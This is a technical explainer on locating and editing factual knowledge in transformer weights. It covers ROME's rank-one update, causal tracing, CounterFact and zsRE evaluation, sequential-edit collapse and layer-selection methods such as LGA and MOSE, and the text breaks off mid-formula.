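# Editing Knowledge and Behaviour at Several Sites in a Transformer

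## Where transformers hold knowledge and how edits are judged

Model editing changes something specific that a trained language model says or does by rewriting a small part of its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. It is an alternative to retraining, which is expensive and can disturb unrelated abilities. An editor might correct an outdated fact, such as the name of a head of state, or remove an unwanted habit. Some methods change one matrix in one layer, while others divide the change among several layers or make separate changes at different depths. Whether editing several places helps depends on how researchers measure success and on how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, retrieves stored knowledge.

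### One prompt through the model

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. From then on it keeps one running vector at every token position, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward module, usually called the MLP, and both add their output to the stream. For layer l at one position,

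h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where h is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes persists unless a later layer removes it. A change in layer 5 therefore reaches every layer above it.

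Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, while the MLP works on each position separately. The computation at "Tower" therefore can't use the later words "is in the city of", which show that the question concerns a location. *But is it really in Rome*, an online investigation of one editing method, concludes from this that the MLPs at that position write many facts about the tower into the stream, and that attention at the final token later picks out the relevant one.

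Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, measured this process in GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J, two older models widely used in editing research. They took the 50 vocabulary items ranked highest by the residual stream at the subject's last token and counted how many occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Stark and armor. Disabling ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they disabled attention instead.

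Information about the relation ("is in the city of") reaches the final token next, and information about the subject follows. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking its attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%. Attention usually performs the last step, too. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention module's output at the final token had the answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLPs.

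### The MLP as a memory

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first expands the incoming vector, typically to four times its width, and a nonlinear function then acts on the result. Editing researchers call the expanded vector the key, k. The second matrix, the down-projection W, maps the key back to the width of the residual stream and produces the value, v:

v = W k.

(Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

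This product is a weighted sum of the columns of W, with the entries of k as weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each hidden unit is a memory cell that responds to some pattern in the text, and that its column favours the words that tend to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this sum.

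Most editing methods treat the whole vector k as the address of a memory, a coarser reading that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced to this field. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of V are the corresponding values, then W is a matrix for which WK ≈ V. If all keys had length one and were at right angles to each other, W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … would be a perfect memory, because multiplying it by k₂ would make every term zero except the second, which would become v₂. Real keys overlap, so each lookup also returns traces of other values.

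This suggests that a fact can be edited by finding the key that the model computes at "Tower", finding a value that would lead it to answer "Rome", and changing W so that the key returns that value while other keys return nearly what they did before. The main hazard is that keys overlap, so the edit will also shift the values returned for any subject whose key resembles the Eiffel Tower's.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give a rival account of what MLPs do in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects with attributes. The facts ended up in the subject embeddings, and the MLP learned only to select the attribute that matched the relation. With suitably re-initialised embeddings, the same frozen MLP handled entirely new pairings, which a table of stored facts could not do. The model is small and artificial, and Geva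 and colleagues found relatively few subject attributes in the raw embeddings of GPT-2. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using the key-value view to explain where training originally put a fact, even though that view describes well what a change to W can accomplish.

### What a site is, and why one fact may need several

A site is a place in the model where an edit acts: a layer, a module or matrix within that layer, and sometimes a token position. The model applies the same matrix W at every token, so W itself has no position. The token position determines the key, which an editor usually reads at the last token of the subject.

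Researchers often choose where to edit by causal tracing, in which they corrupt the prompt, restore one internal state at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Meng and colleagues used it to find an "early site" in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token and a "late site" in the last layers at the end of the prompt. Their method, ROME, changes one down-projection matrix at the early site, while the later methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread their changes over several consecutive layers.

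The recall process suggests that one fact depends on more than one site. Many early MLPs contribute to the description of the subject. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, also hold some associations. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the attribute. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also describes "relation heads", which respond to the words expressing the relation and promote a whole set of plausible answers, regardless of the subject. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, such a head would promote city names in general, and would still do so after an edit to the tower's entry.

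The important sites may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found that early MLPs mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The tests did not fully agree, because restoring early attention states in the Qwen-based models had a large effect but cutting those states off had little. The researchers used a third test, which blocks a module's output altogether, to support their conclusion. This difference between families is plausible but less secure than the GPT result.

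### Factual edits, behavioural edits and safety tuning

A factual edit replaces the object in a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Paris) becomes (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Rome). The change works in one direction, from subject to object. *But is it really in Rome* reports that the edited model's output described the tower as a Roman landmark only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt asked about Rome's sights without those words, the model behaved as if it had not been edited.

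A behavioural edit changes how a model acts across a class of prompts, for example by making it refuse dangerous requests or stopping it from repeating the same sentence. Such an edit may have no subject token from which to read a key and no single right answer to write in as the value, so an editor needs another way to choose the site and the target. Some projects fall between knowledge editing and behavioural editing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions editing to protect privacy, reduce bias and inject harmful content.

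Models usually learn to refuse through safety tuning. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers train the model further on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Many models with "Instruct" or "Chat" in their names, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat, have had this training. Because refusal is stored in the same weights that editing changes, an edit may aim to strengthen it, or may damage it by accident while changing something else.

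Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in added memory modules, adapters or retrieved prompt text, so they fall outside the subject of editing at chosen sites.

### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

Researchers judge a factual edit by its efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Efficacy means that the edit works on its own prompt, so the model now completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". Generalisation means that the edit also works on other wordings. In a demanding example from the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the edited model is given a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the tower and treats the destination as Rome. Specificity means that nothing else changes, so the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

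CounterFact, built by Meng and colleagues, is one of two test sets that dominate the field. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to insert, two paraphrases of it, and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. Efficacy is the share of edits that make the new answer more probable than the old one, and generalisation applies the same test to the paraphrases. Specificity is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the old answer stays more probable. These scores need a baseline because unedited GPT-2 XL assigns the false answer a higher probability in 22.2% of cases and passes 78.1% of the neighbourhood prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer shows why all three measures are necessary. It reached 100% efficacy and 87.9% generalisation, but specificity fell to 40.4%.

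The other set, zsRE, consists of questions and answers. The slice that Meng and colleagues used has 10,000 records, each with a fact, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, editing barely changed the specificity score, which stayed within about a point of the unedited model's 24.2% for every method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put a sample of 2,000 zsRE specificity questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its answers agreed with the reference answers only about 33% of the time. Yet the usual token-by-token score was 40.6% on the questions where they agreed and 37.6% where they did not. Because the score depends so little on whether the model knows a fact, it is weak evidence of whether an edit preserved that fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output probabilities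 before and after the edit, without a reference answer.

### Forced answers and free generation

Efficacy is also hard to measure because the score depends on how the model produces its answer. In teacher forcing, the tester feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks at each step whether it would have predicted the next token. A model that gets the first word wrong still receives the right one before predicting the second. In free generation, also called autoregressive decoding, the model continues from its own words, so an early mistake can make the rest wrong. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure for this reason. Some evaluations are even more lenient than teacher forcing. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in scoring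 text efficacy on only the first token of the answer.

Yang and colleagues compared the usual test with a more realistic one. The usual test uses teacher forcing, stops at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partial matches. In the realistic test, the model receives a task instruction and writes until it stops naturally, and another language model judges the answer. They ran both tests on zsRE, CounterFact and their own QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions. The results below are for Llama-3-8B with one edit at a time.

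| Method | Test set | Efficacy, customary test | Efficacy, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | zsRE | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| ROME | CounterFact | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| ROME | QAEdit | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | zsRE | 98.2% | 80.3% |
| MEMIT | CounterFact | 99.8% | 88.2% |
| MEMIT | QAEdit | 96.7% | 64.9% |

The study's headline comparison shows a larger gap, between about 96% in earlier reports and 38.5% on QAEdit. The 38.5% is an average across six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. Two of these methods, which store edits in added modules, lower the average with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME and MEMIT scored 58.5% and 55.2%.

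Teacher forcing also accounts for less of the gap than output length does. With a task instruction in the prompt, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered MEMIT's score on Llama-3-8B from 90.7% to 78.6%. Letting the model continue past the length of the correct answer lowered it from 70.4% to 52.9% under the stricter judge. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept repeating it or added something false.

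Teacher forcing remains common. *KLOD* (2026) uses it for its main results, and its main conclusions held in a free-generation check on 500 CounterFact cases. Teacher-forced scores may therefore still be useful for ranking methods, even where they overstate how often an edited model would answer correctly in use.

### Batch and sequential editing

Most of these results concern a single edit to a fresh copy of the model, but anyone maintaining a model would need to make many. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish batch editing, which computes many edits jointly, from sequential editing, which applies edits one after another to the same model. Sequential batch editing applies groups of edits one after another.

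Whether edits are made together or in sequence makes a large difference. A batch computation uses all the new key-value pairs at once and can find a compromise among them. A sequential method works on weights that earlier edits have already changed, and its calculation does not protect those edits unless it keeps a record of them. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to give Llama-3-8B five successive groups of 20 edits, success on the first group fell sharply as later groups were added. After 1,000 single edits in sequence, MEMIT's efficacy on that model was zero even under the lenient test.

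Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. They attribute the failure to growth in the edited weights. The upper bound on the size of the weights rises in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, but only logarithmically if it takes the earlier keys into account. They also derive a sequential update that gives the same weights as a batch computation, so the bound stays constant. The equivalence is exact when the edit changes one layer, or several layers with independent targets. It may not hold when a change in an early layer alters the keys that later layers receive, as happens in MEMIT.

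## ROME: rewriting one fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022, mainly to test where GPT models store facts. It edits a single matrix, and they warned that it was not a practical tool for large-scale changes. Researchers still compare newer editors with ROME, and many of those editors follow its basic procedure.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first had to choose a layer. Causal tracing helps by putting the same prompt through the model in three runs.

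In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researchers save every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which obscures the landmark's identity and lowers the probability of "Paris". In the restoration run, they add the noise again but overwrite one state, at one layer and one token position, with its saved clean version, then let the rest of the computation run normally. If "Paris" becomes likely again, the restored state carried information that the model needed for its answer.

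The test used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from an average of 27.0%. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average. Meng and colleagues then restored module outputs instead of whole states. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

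Those two module figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at a time, because restoring one MLP output alone had almost no effect. Tracing therefore points to a band of middle layers rather than a single layer. A further test, in which the researchers froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state, supported the role of the MLPs. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one higher up worked about as well as before. The clean information from the lower layers evidently had to pass through the middle MLPs to have an effect.

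The pattern holds on average, but not for every fact. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and the last token, "Electric", hardly mattered. The method also needs strong noise, since weak noise barely changes the answer and leaves little to restore.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. They chose layer 18 for GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the MLP effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), one of the later studies to test whether tracing finds the best layer, reports that the default for GPT-J is layer 6, also chosen from averaged traces.

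### Computing the edit

Suppose the edit should move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. ROME begins with the key k at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". That vector varies somewhat with the preceding words, so the editor places short random snippets of text before the name and averages the results. Skipping this step lowered ROME's overall score on CounterFact from 89.2 to 86.1. (The score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity.)

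The next step finds the value v. The editor keeps all weights frozen, replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model outputs "Rome". Editing researchers often call the result the target state. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", because the new vector might otherwise stop the model from identifying the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a whole edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

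It remains to change W so that k returns v. The difference v − Wk, between the target and what the layer returns now, is the edit residual. ROME's solution is

W′ = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where u = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k confirms that it works. The denominator cancels, the residual is added to Wk, and the result is exactly v.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. ROME assumes that training left W as the best fit to all the stored pairs, with keys K and values V, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The edited matrix W′ should fit those pairs as closely as possible while satisfying W′k = v. Enforcing this condition with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting WKKᵀ = VKᵀ and writing C for KKᵀ gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition W′k = v then gives Λ = u.

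A matrix of this form has rank one, which gives the method its name. It shifts the output for every input x along the same direction, u, by the amount (C⁻¹k)ᵀx.

Nobody has a list of the keys that a model stored in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample. They ran Wikipedia articles through the model, collected 100,000 keys from all kinds of tokens, and averaged the products kkᵀ to get the keys' second moment. This average is large in directions where ordinary keys have large components. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ shrinks its components in those directions, so the edit responds much more to what is unusual about the Eiffel Tower's key than to features it shares with most other text.

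### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let W be the identity matrix, which maps every key to itself, and let C = diag(4, 1), so that ordinary keys have four times as much squared length along the first axis as the second. The edit should map the key k = (1, 1) to v = (1, 3).

Here C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and its product with k is 1.25. The residual is (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). Dividing by 1.25 gives u = (0, 1.6), and the change to W is

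[[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]].

The table compares this edit with one that ignores C and treats both axes alike.

| Key | Value before | Value after, using C | Value after, ignoring C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), a common key | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), a rare key | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 2) |

Both versions succeed on the edited key. With C, the output for the common key shifts by 0.4 instead of 1, but the output for the rare key shifts by 1.6 instead of 1. Weighting the squared shifts by how heavily ordinary keys use each axis gives a total disturbance of 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 1.6² = 3.2, compared with 5 without C. This is the smallest total possible for any change that meets the condition exactly.

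C therefore limits the edit's effect on ordinary text on average, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular fact is preserved. This edit would most affect what the model recalls about an obscure landmark whose key lies mostly along the rare axis.

### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. They compared it with several alternatives, including MEND, which trains a separate network to produce the weight changes, and fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight can change.

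| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capped fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Capped fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
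| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Every method could insert the new answer, but ROME stood out in 2022 because its edits also carried over to paraphrases without spreading to most neighbouring subjects. Its advantage was smaller on zsRE, where its efficacy was 99.8% but a version of MEND trained on that dataset handled paraphrases better.

The team also tried ROME at other layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, in line with the averaged traces.

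Text generated by the edited models had some problems that the scores did not capture. Fifteen volunteers compared passages from models edited with ROME and with capped fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they also found it somewhat less fluent. Some edits also made the model describe the subject as a different kind of thing. After an edit crediting Microsoft with the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J, a larger model, still described it as a game after the same edit.

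Even a single edit had a measurable effect on neighbours. Specificity fell by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J.

### Many edits in sequence

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used ROME to make one edit after another to GPT-J. ROME performed well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were all about 50%, the level expected from guessing. On zsRE, accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

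Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked the decline in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL by drawing four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts and applying each set one fact at a time. At first, almost every new edit succeeded, but specificity fell steadily, the model lost more and more of its earlier edits, and it got worse at general language tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose nearly all its earlier edits and fail at the language tasks, and further edits soon stopped working.

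They called the edits responsible "disabling edits". Most edits moved the layer's weights only slightly, while a disabling edit moved them about 400 times as far. Editing the same fact broke the model even when it was the first edit, so accumulated damage from earlier edits could not be the cause. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) likewise reported that a single ROME edit could collapse each of the three models it covered.

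Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli took disabling edits to be a fundamental limitation of ROME. A few months later, *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced them to the released code. The published formula uses one key throughout, the average over random prefixes, but the code used the key from the bare prompt in some places. The denominator (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is always positive with a single key, but it can come close to zero when two different keys are used, which makes the weight change very large. In the worked example, using (1, −0.2) as the bare-prompt key would cut the denominator from 1.25 to 0.05 and raise u from (0, 1.6) to (0, 64).

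*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also identified the mixed keys as a cause, along with the way transformers represent the first token of a text. Their internal vectors for that token are distributed differently from those for other tokens, so when the subject comes first in the prompt, its bare-prompt key may be very different from the averaged one.

Using the averaged key everywhere removed the sudden collapses. The table gives results for the same 5,000 CounterFact facts on GPT-J.

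| Code | How the edits were applied | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Each to a fresh model | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Corrected | Each to a fresh model | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| Original | All in sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Corrected | All in sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

The correction preserved the edits but did not protect neighbouring facts. Specificity still fell by 21 points when the edits accumulated. By the end, the true answer to a neighbourhood prompt was on average only 0.16 percentage points more probable than the inserted one. For unedited GPT-J in the 2022 tests, the gap was 7.3 points. General language ability also kept declining, and the team described this slower decline as an inherent limitation of ROME.

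Faulty code probably caused some of ROME's collapse in the 2022 comparison, which predates the correction. That code did not cause the gradual loss of specificity, which matters more for anyone deciding whether editing one site is enough.

### Why one matrix must trade success against preservation

The gradual damage follows from the mathematics of the update. For a single edit, the smallest possible disturbance to ordinary keys, in the weighted sense used in the worked example, is

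|v − Wk|² / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

In the example this is 4 / 1.25 = 3.2. It is zero only when the layer already returns the right value, so any edit that changes that value disturbs something. It also grows with the square of the residual, so doubling the size of the required change quadruples the damage.

An editor can reduce the damage by accepting a less exact edit. Liu and colleagues express this trade-off as a weighted sum of two errors, one on the new facts and one on the old. ROME is the limiting case in which the weight on the new facts becomes infinite. With equal weights, every entry of the change in the example shrinks to five ninths of its original value. The output for the common key then moves by 0.22 and the output for the rare key by 0.89, but the edited key returns (1, 2.11) instead of (1, 3). The trade-off also appears in real models. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues found that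 when the number of edits was small, ROME generalised better than their softer method but had slightly lower specificity. They thought ROME's exact constraint was the likely reason. In *DOW-KE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the limited capacity of single-layer editing to the need for one linear operator to balance efficacy against specificity.

Multiple edits can also interfere with one another. Suppose the first edit damaged the rare key (0, 1), and a maintainer uses ROME again to restore its old value. The second change is [[0, 0], [0, −1.6]]. The rare key is now right, but (1, 1) returns (1, 1.4), so most of the first edit is lost. C does not prevent this, because it describes only ordinary text. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives the general result that each new edit adds an interference term to the values of other keys. These terms accumulate, and they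 are zero only if the keys are orthogonal.

Solving for both edits together would avoid the conflict. The matrix [[1, 0], [2, 1]] returns (1, 3) for the key (1, 1) and (0, 1) for the key (0, 1). But it moves the output for the common key by 2, five times as far as the first edit did alone. No other matrix meets both conditions, so there is no freedom left to protect other keys. In general, if keys have d dimensions, setting exact values for d independent keys determines the whole matrix.

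Recall usually tolerates some error, which leaves room for more associations. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) expresses the storage limit of an idealised memory in terms of p log p / d², where p is the number of associations and d the dimension. The number of facts such a memory can hold therefore grows almost as fast as the number of entries in the matrix. An editor has less room because training has already filled the matrix with associations, most of which must stay intact even though they have not been identified. MEMIT and AlphaEdit ease this constraint by editing several layers.

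## Experiments on which site to edit

Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL and then edited a layer there, but tracing alone cannot show that a site is a good place to edit. Tracing restores an internal state to test whether information about a fact passes through a site while the model answers. Only an edit can show whether changing the site produces the new answer, and only further tests of specificity and general ability can show how much damage the edit does. A site could do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

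### Tracing effects and edit success

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better at layers where tracing finds more information. For each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to edit the fact at each of nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

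At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were slightly harder to change. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits at layer 6 still reached an average score of 99%.

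These percentages need to be interpreted carefully because there was little variation to explain. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably comes mostly from its failure at that layer. ROME changes the value at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention module remains to carry that value to the end of the prompt. But the result also held for paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for a second way of locating facts, which sets internal states to zero instead of restoring them.

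Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it had produced when noise obscured the subject. In the variant closest to tracing, they edited the model to give the right answer when the subject was noisy. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Two of the methods, MEMIT and a form of fine-tuning, changed the same five layers that tracing had restored, but tracing predicted their success no better.

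Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others add to the residual stream. One difficulty they point out is that swapping layers badly damages a transformer, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the finding. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, cite a 2024 follow-up by Hase that extends it to more models. They also cite a study on synthetic data in which tracing scores poorly predicted how much an edit distorted the model's representations of other entities, so tracing may not predict damage either. In their own tests, however, layers chosen by averaging traces over many facts gave better edits than layers chosen at random. Tracing therefore seems somewhat useful for finding a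 generally good layer, even though it does not reveal the best layer for a particular fact.

### Using an edit to test a location

If an edit can succeed where tracing finds little, its success is weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, nevertheless use edits to look for knowledge, by examining what changes elsewhere in the model. They edit one fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT and compare the model's computation before and after, using a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separately trained network that approximates the MLPs with a large set of features, many of which respond to recognisable topics. They use the same transcoder for both versions of the model, so features that appear or disappear are candidates for carrying the new or old knowledge.

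Editing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome removed features such as those for Paris landmarks and the French Revolution, and added features such as those for Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy. The edit evidently changed associations beyond the name of the city.

The positions of these features are harder to interpret. Many new features appeared in layers 7–10 at the subject's last token, but MEMIT had changed layers 3–10, so the researchers' choice of layers could explain the cluster. One feature in layer 7 recurred in 12 of 25 edits, across unrelated facts, and Friedman and Song suggest that it tracks the editing itself rather than the fact being edited. The disappearance of Paris features in layers 15–25 at the final token is more informative because MEMIT did not change those layers. It suggests where the model read out the old answer.

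The method also needs strict filtering. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the average edited graph counted as having appeared, but only 14.0% moved more than features did on neighbouring, unedited facts.

Friedman and Song checked the selected features by activating them in the unedited model. In 24 edits, activating the top 5% of the features that had appeared raised the new answer's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, by 9.98. Activating an equal number of features chosen by their influence on the answer raised it by 5.90. For suppressing the old answer, their selection was no better than the influence ranking. The evidence that these features carry information is therefore stronger for the new answer than for the old one. This evidence concerns how the model uses the fact rather than which weights originally held it.

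### One layer for a whole model

Datta and colleagues tested whether models have "golden" layers, where editing every fact works about as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. They measured this directly by applying the corrected version of ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using five datasets.

In five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, there was no statistically significant difference in efficacy between the best fixed layer and the best layer for each fact. Most of the remaining gaps were small. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 98.7%, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The largest reported gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where the fixed layer scored 82.6% compared with 89.0% on GPT-2 XL, and 85.4% compared with 93.0% on Gemma.

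The best fixed layer in GPT-2 XL was between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, close to the layer 18 that Meng and colleagues chose. It ranged from 4 to 19 in Llama and from 13 to 35 in Gemma. Much of this spread may be unimportant, because many layers performed almost equally well. On CounterFact, for example, Gemma scored 100% at layer 35 and 99.4% at layer 8.

Trying every layer is slow, so they propose Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which ranks layers without making an edit:

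1. Set aside about a tenth of the edit requests as a sample.
2. For each request and each layer L, compute the gradient of the model's loss on the old answer, g(L), and on the new answer, g′(L). A gradient shows how small changes to the layer's weights would affect the loss.
3. Take the inner product g(L)·g′(L) and add up the results over the sample.
4. Discard layers with outlying totals and choose the highest of the rest.

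The researchers justify the score with a bound. To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the loss on the new answer by δ has size δ/|g′|. Because g·g′ is at most |g||g′|, this size is at most δG/(g·g′), where G is the largest |g| in any layer. A high score therefore guarantees that a small change is enough.

However, a layer with a low score may need only a small change. Suppose layer A has g = (3, 0) and g′ = (2, 1), while layer B has g = (0, 3) and g′ = (4, 0). LGA gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 0, but the new answer needs a change of only 0.25δ in B, compared with 0.45δ in A. A positive score also means that a small step towards the new answer makes the old one more likely too, as might happen if both are city names. The support for LGA therefore comes mainly from its results, including a test in which using the new answer's gradient alone led to worse choices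 of layer.

The table shows efficacy on GPT-2 XL with the corrected ROME. SaLEM is an earlier method that also chooses layers by their gradients.

| How the layer was chosen | CounterFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 100.0% | 89.0% |
| Best fixed layer | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| LGA | 95.9% | 74.8% |
| Averaged causal tracing | 94.2% | 68.9% |
| SaLEM | 79.8% | 40.6% |

LGA ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than a full search and usually chose a better layer than tracing did, but it missed the best layer on both datasets. On GPT-2 XL, it improved on tracing by an average of only 1.94% in a score that combines all the measures.

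The best layer also depends on the measure. In GPT-2 XL, edits in the last layer best preserved unrelated answers (specificity) on all five datasets, presumably because an edit to the subject has so little effect there. Choosing a layer by specificity alone would therefore mean choosing one where editing hardly works.

### One layer for each fact

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSE, a method that chooses a layer for each new fact. MOSE computes the edit residual at every layer and divides it by the size of the layer's down-projection and by the strength of the MLP's activation. It then edits the layer with the smallest result and that layer's two neighbours. The chosen layer responds strongly to the prompt and already returns something close to the required value.

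MOSE also changes the weights in an unusual way. ROME adds a new matrix to W, whereas MOSE multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect vectors but cannot change their lengths. It chooses R to minimise

λ|RWK₀ − WK₀|² + |RWK₁ − V₁|²,

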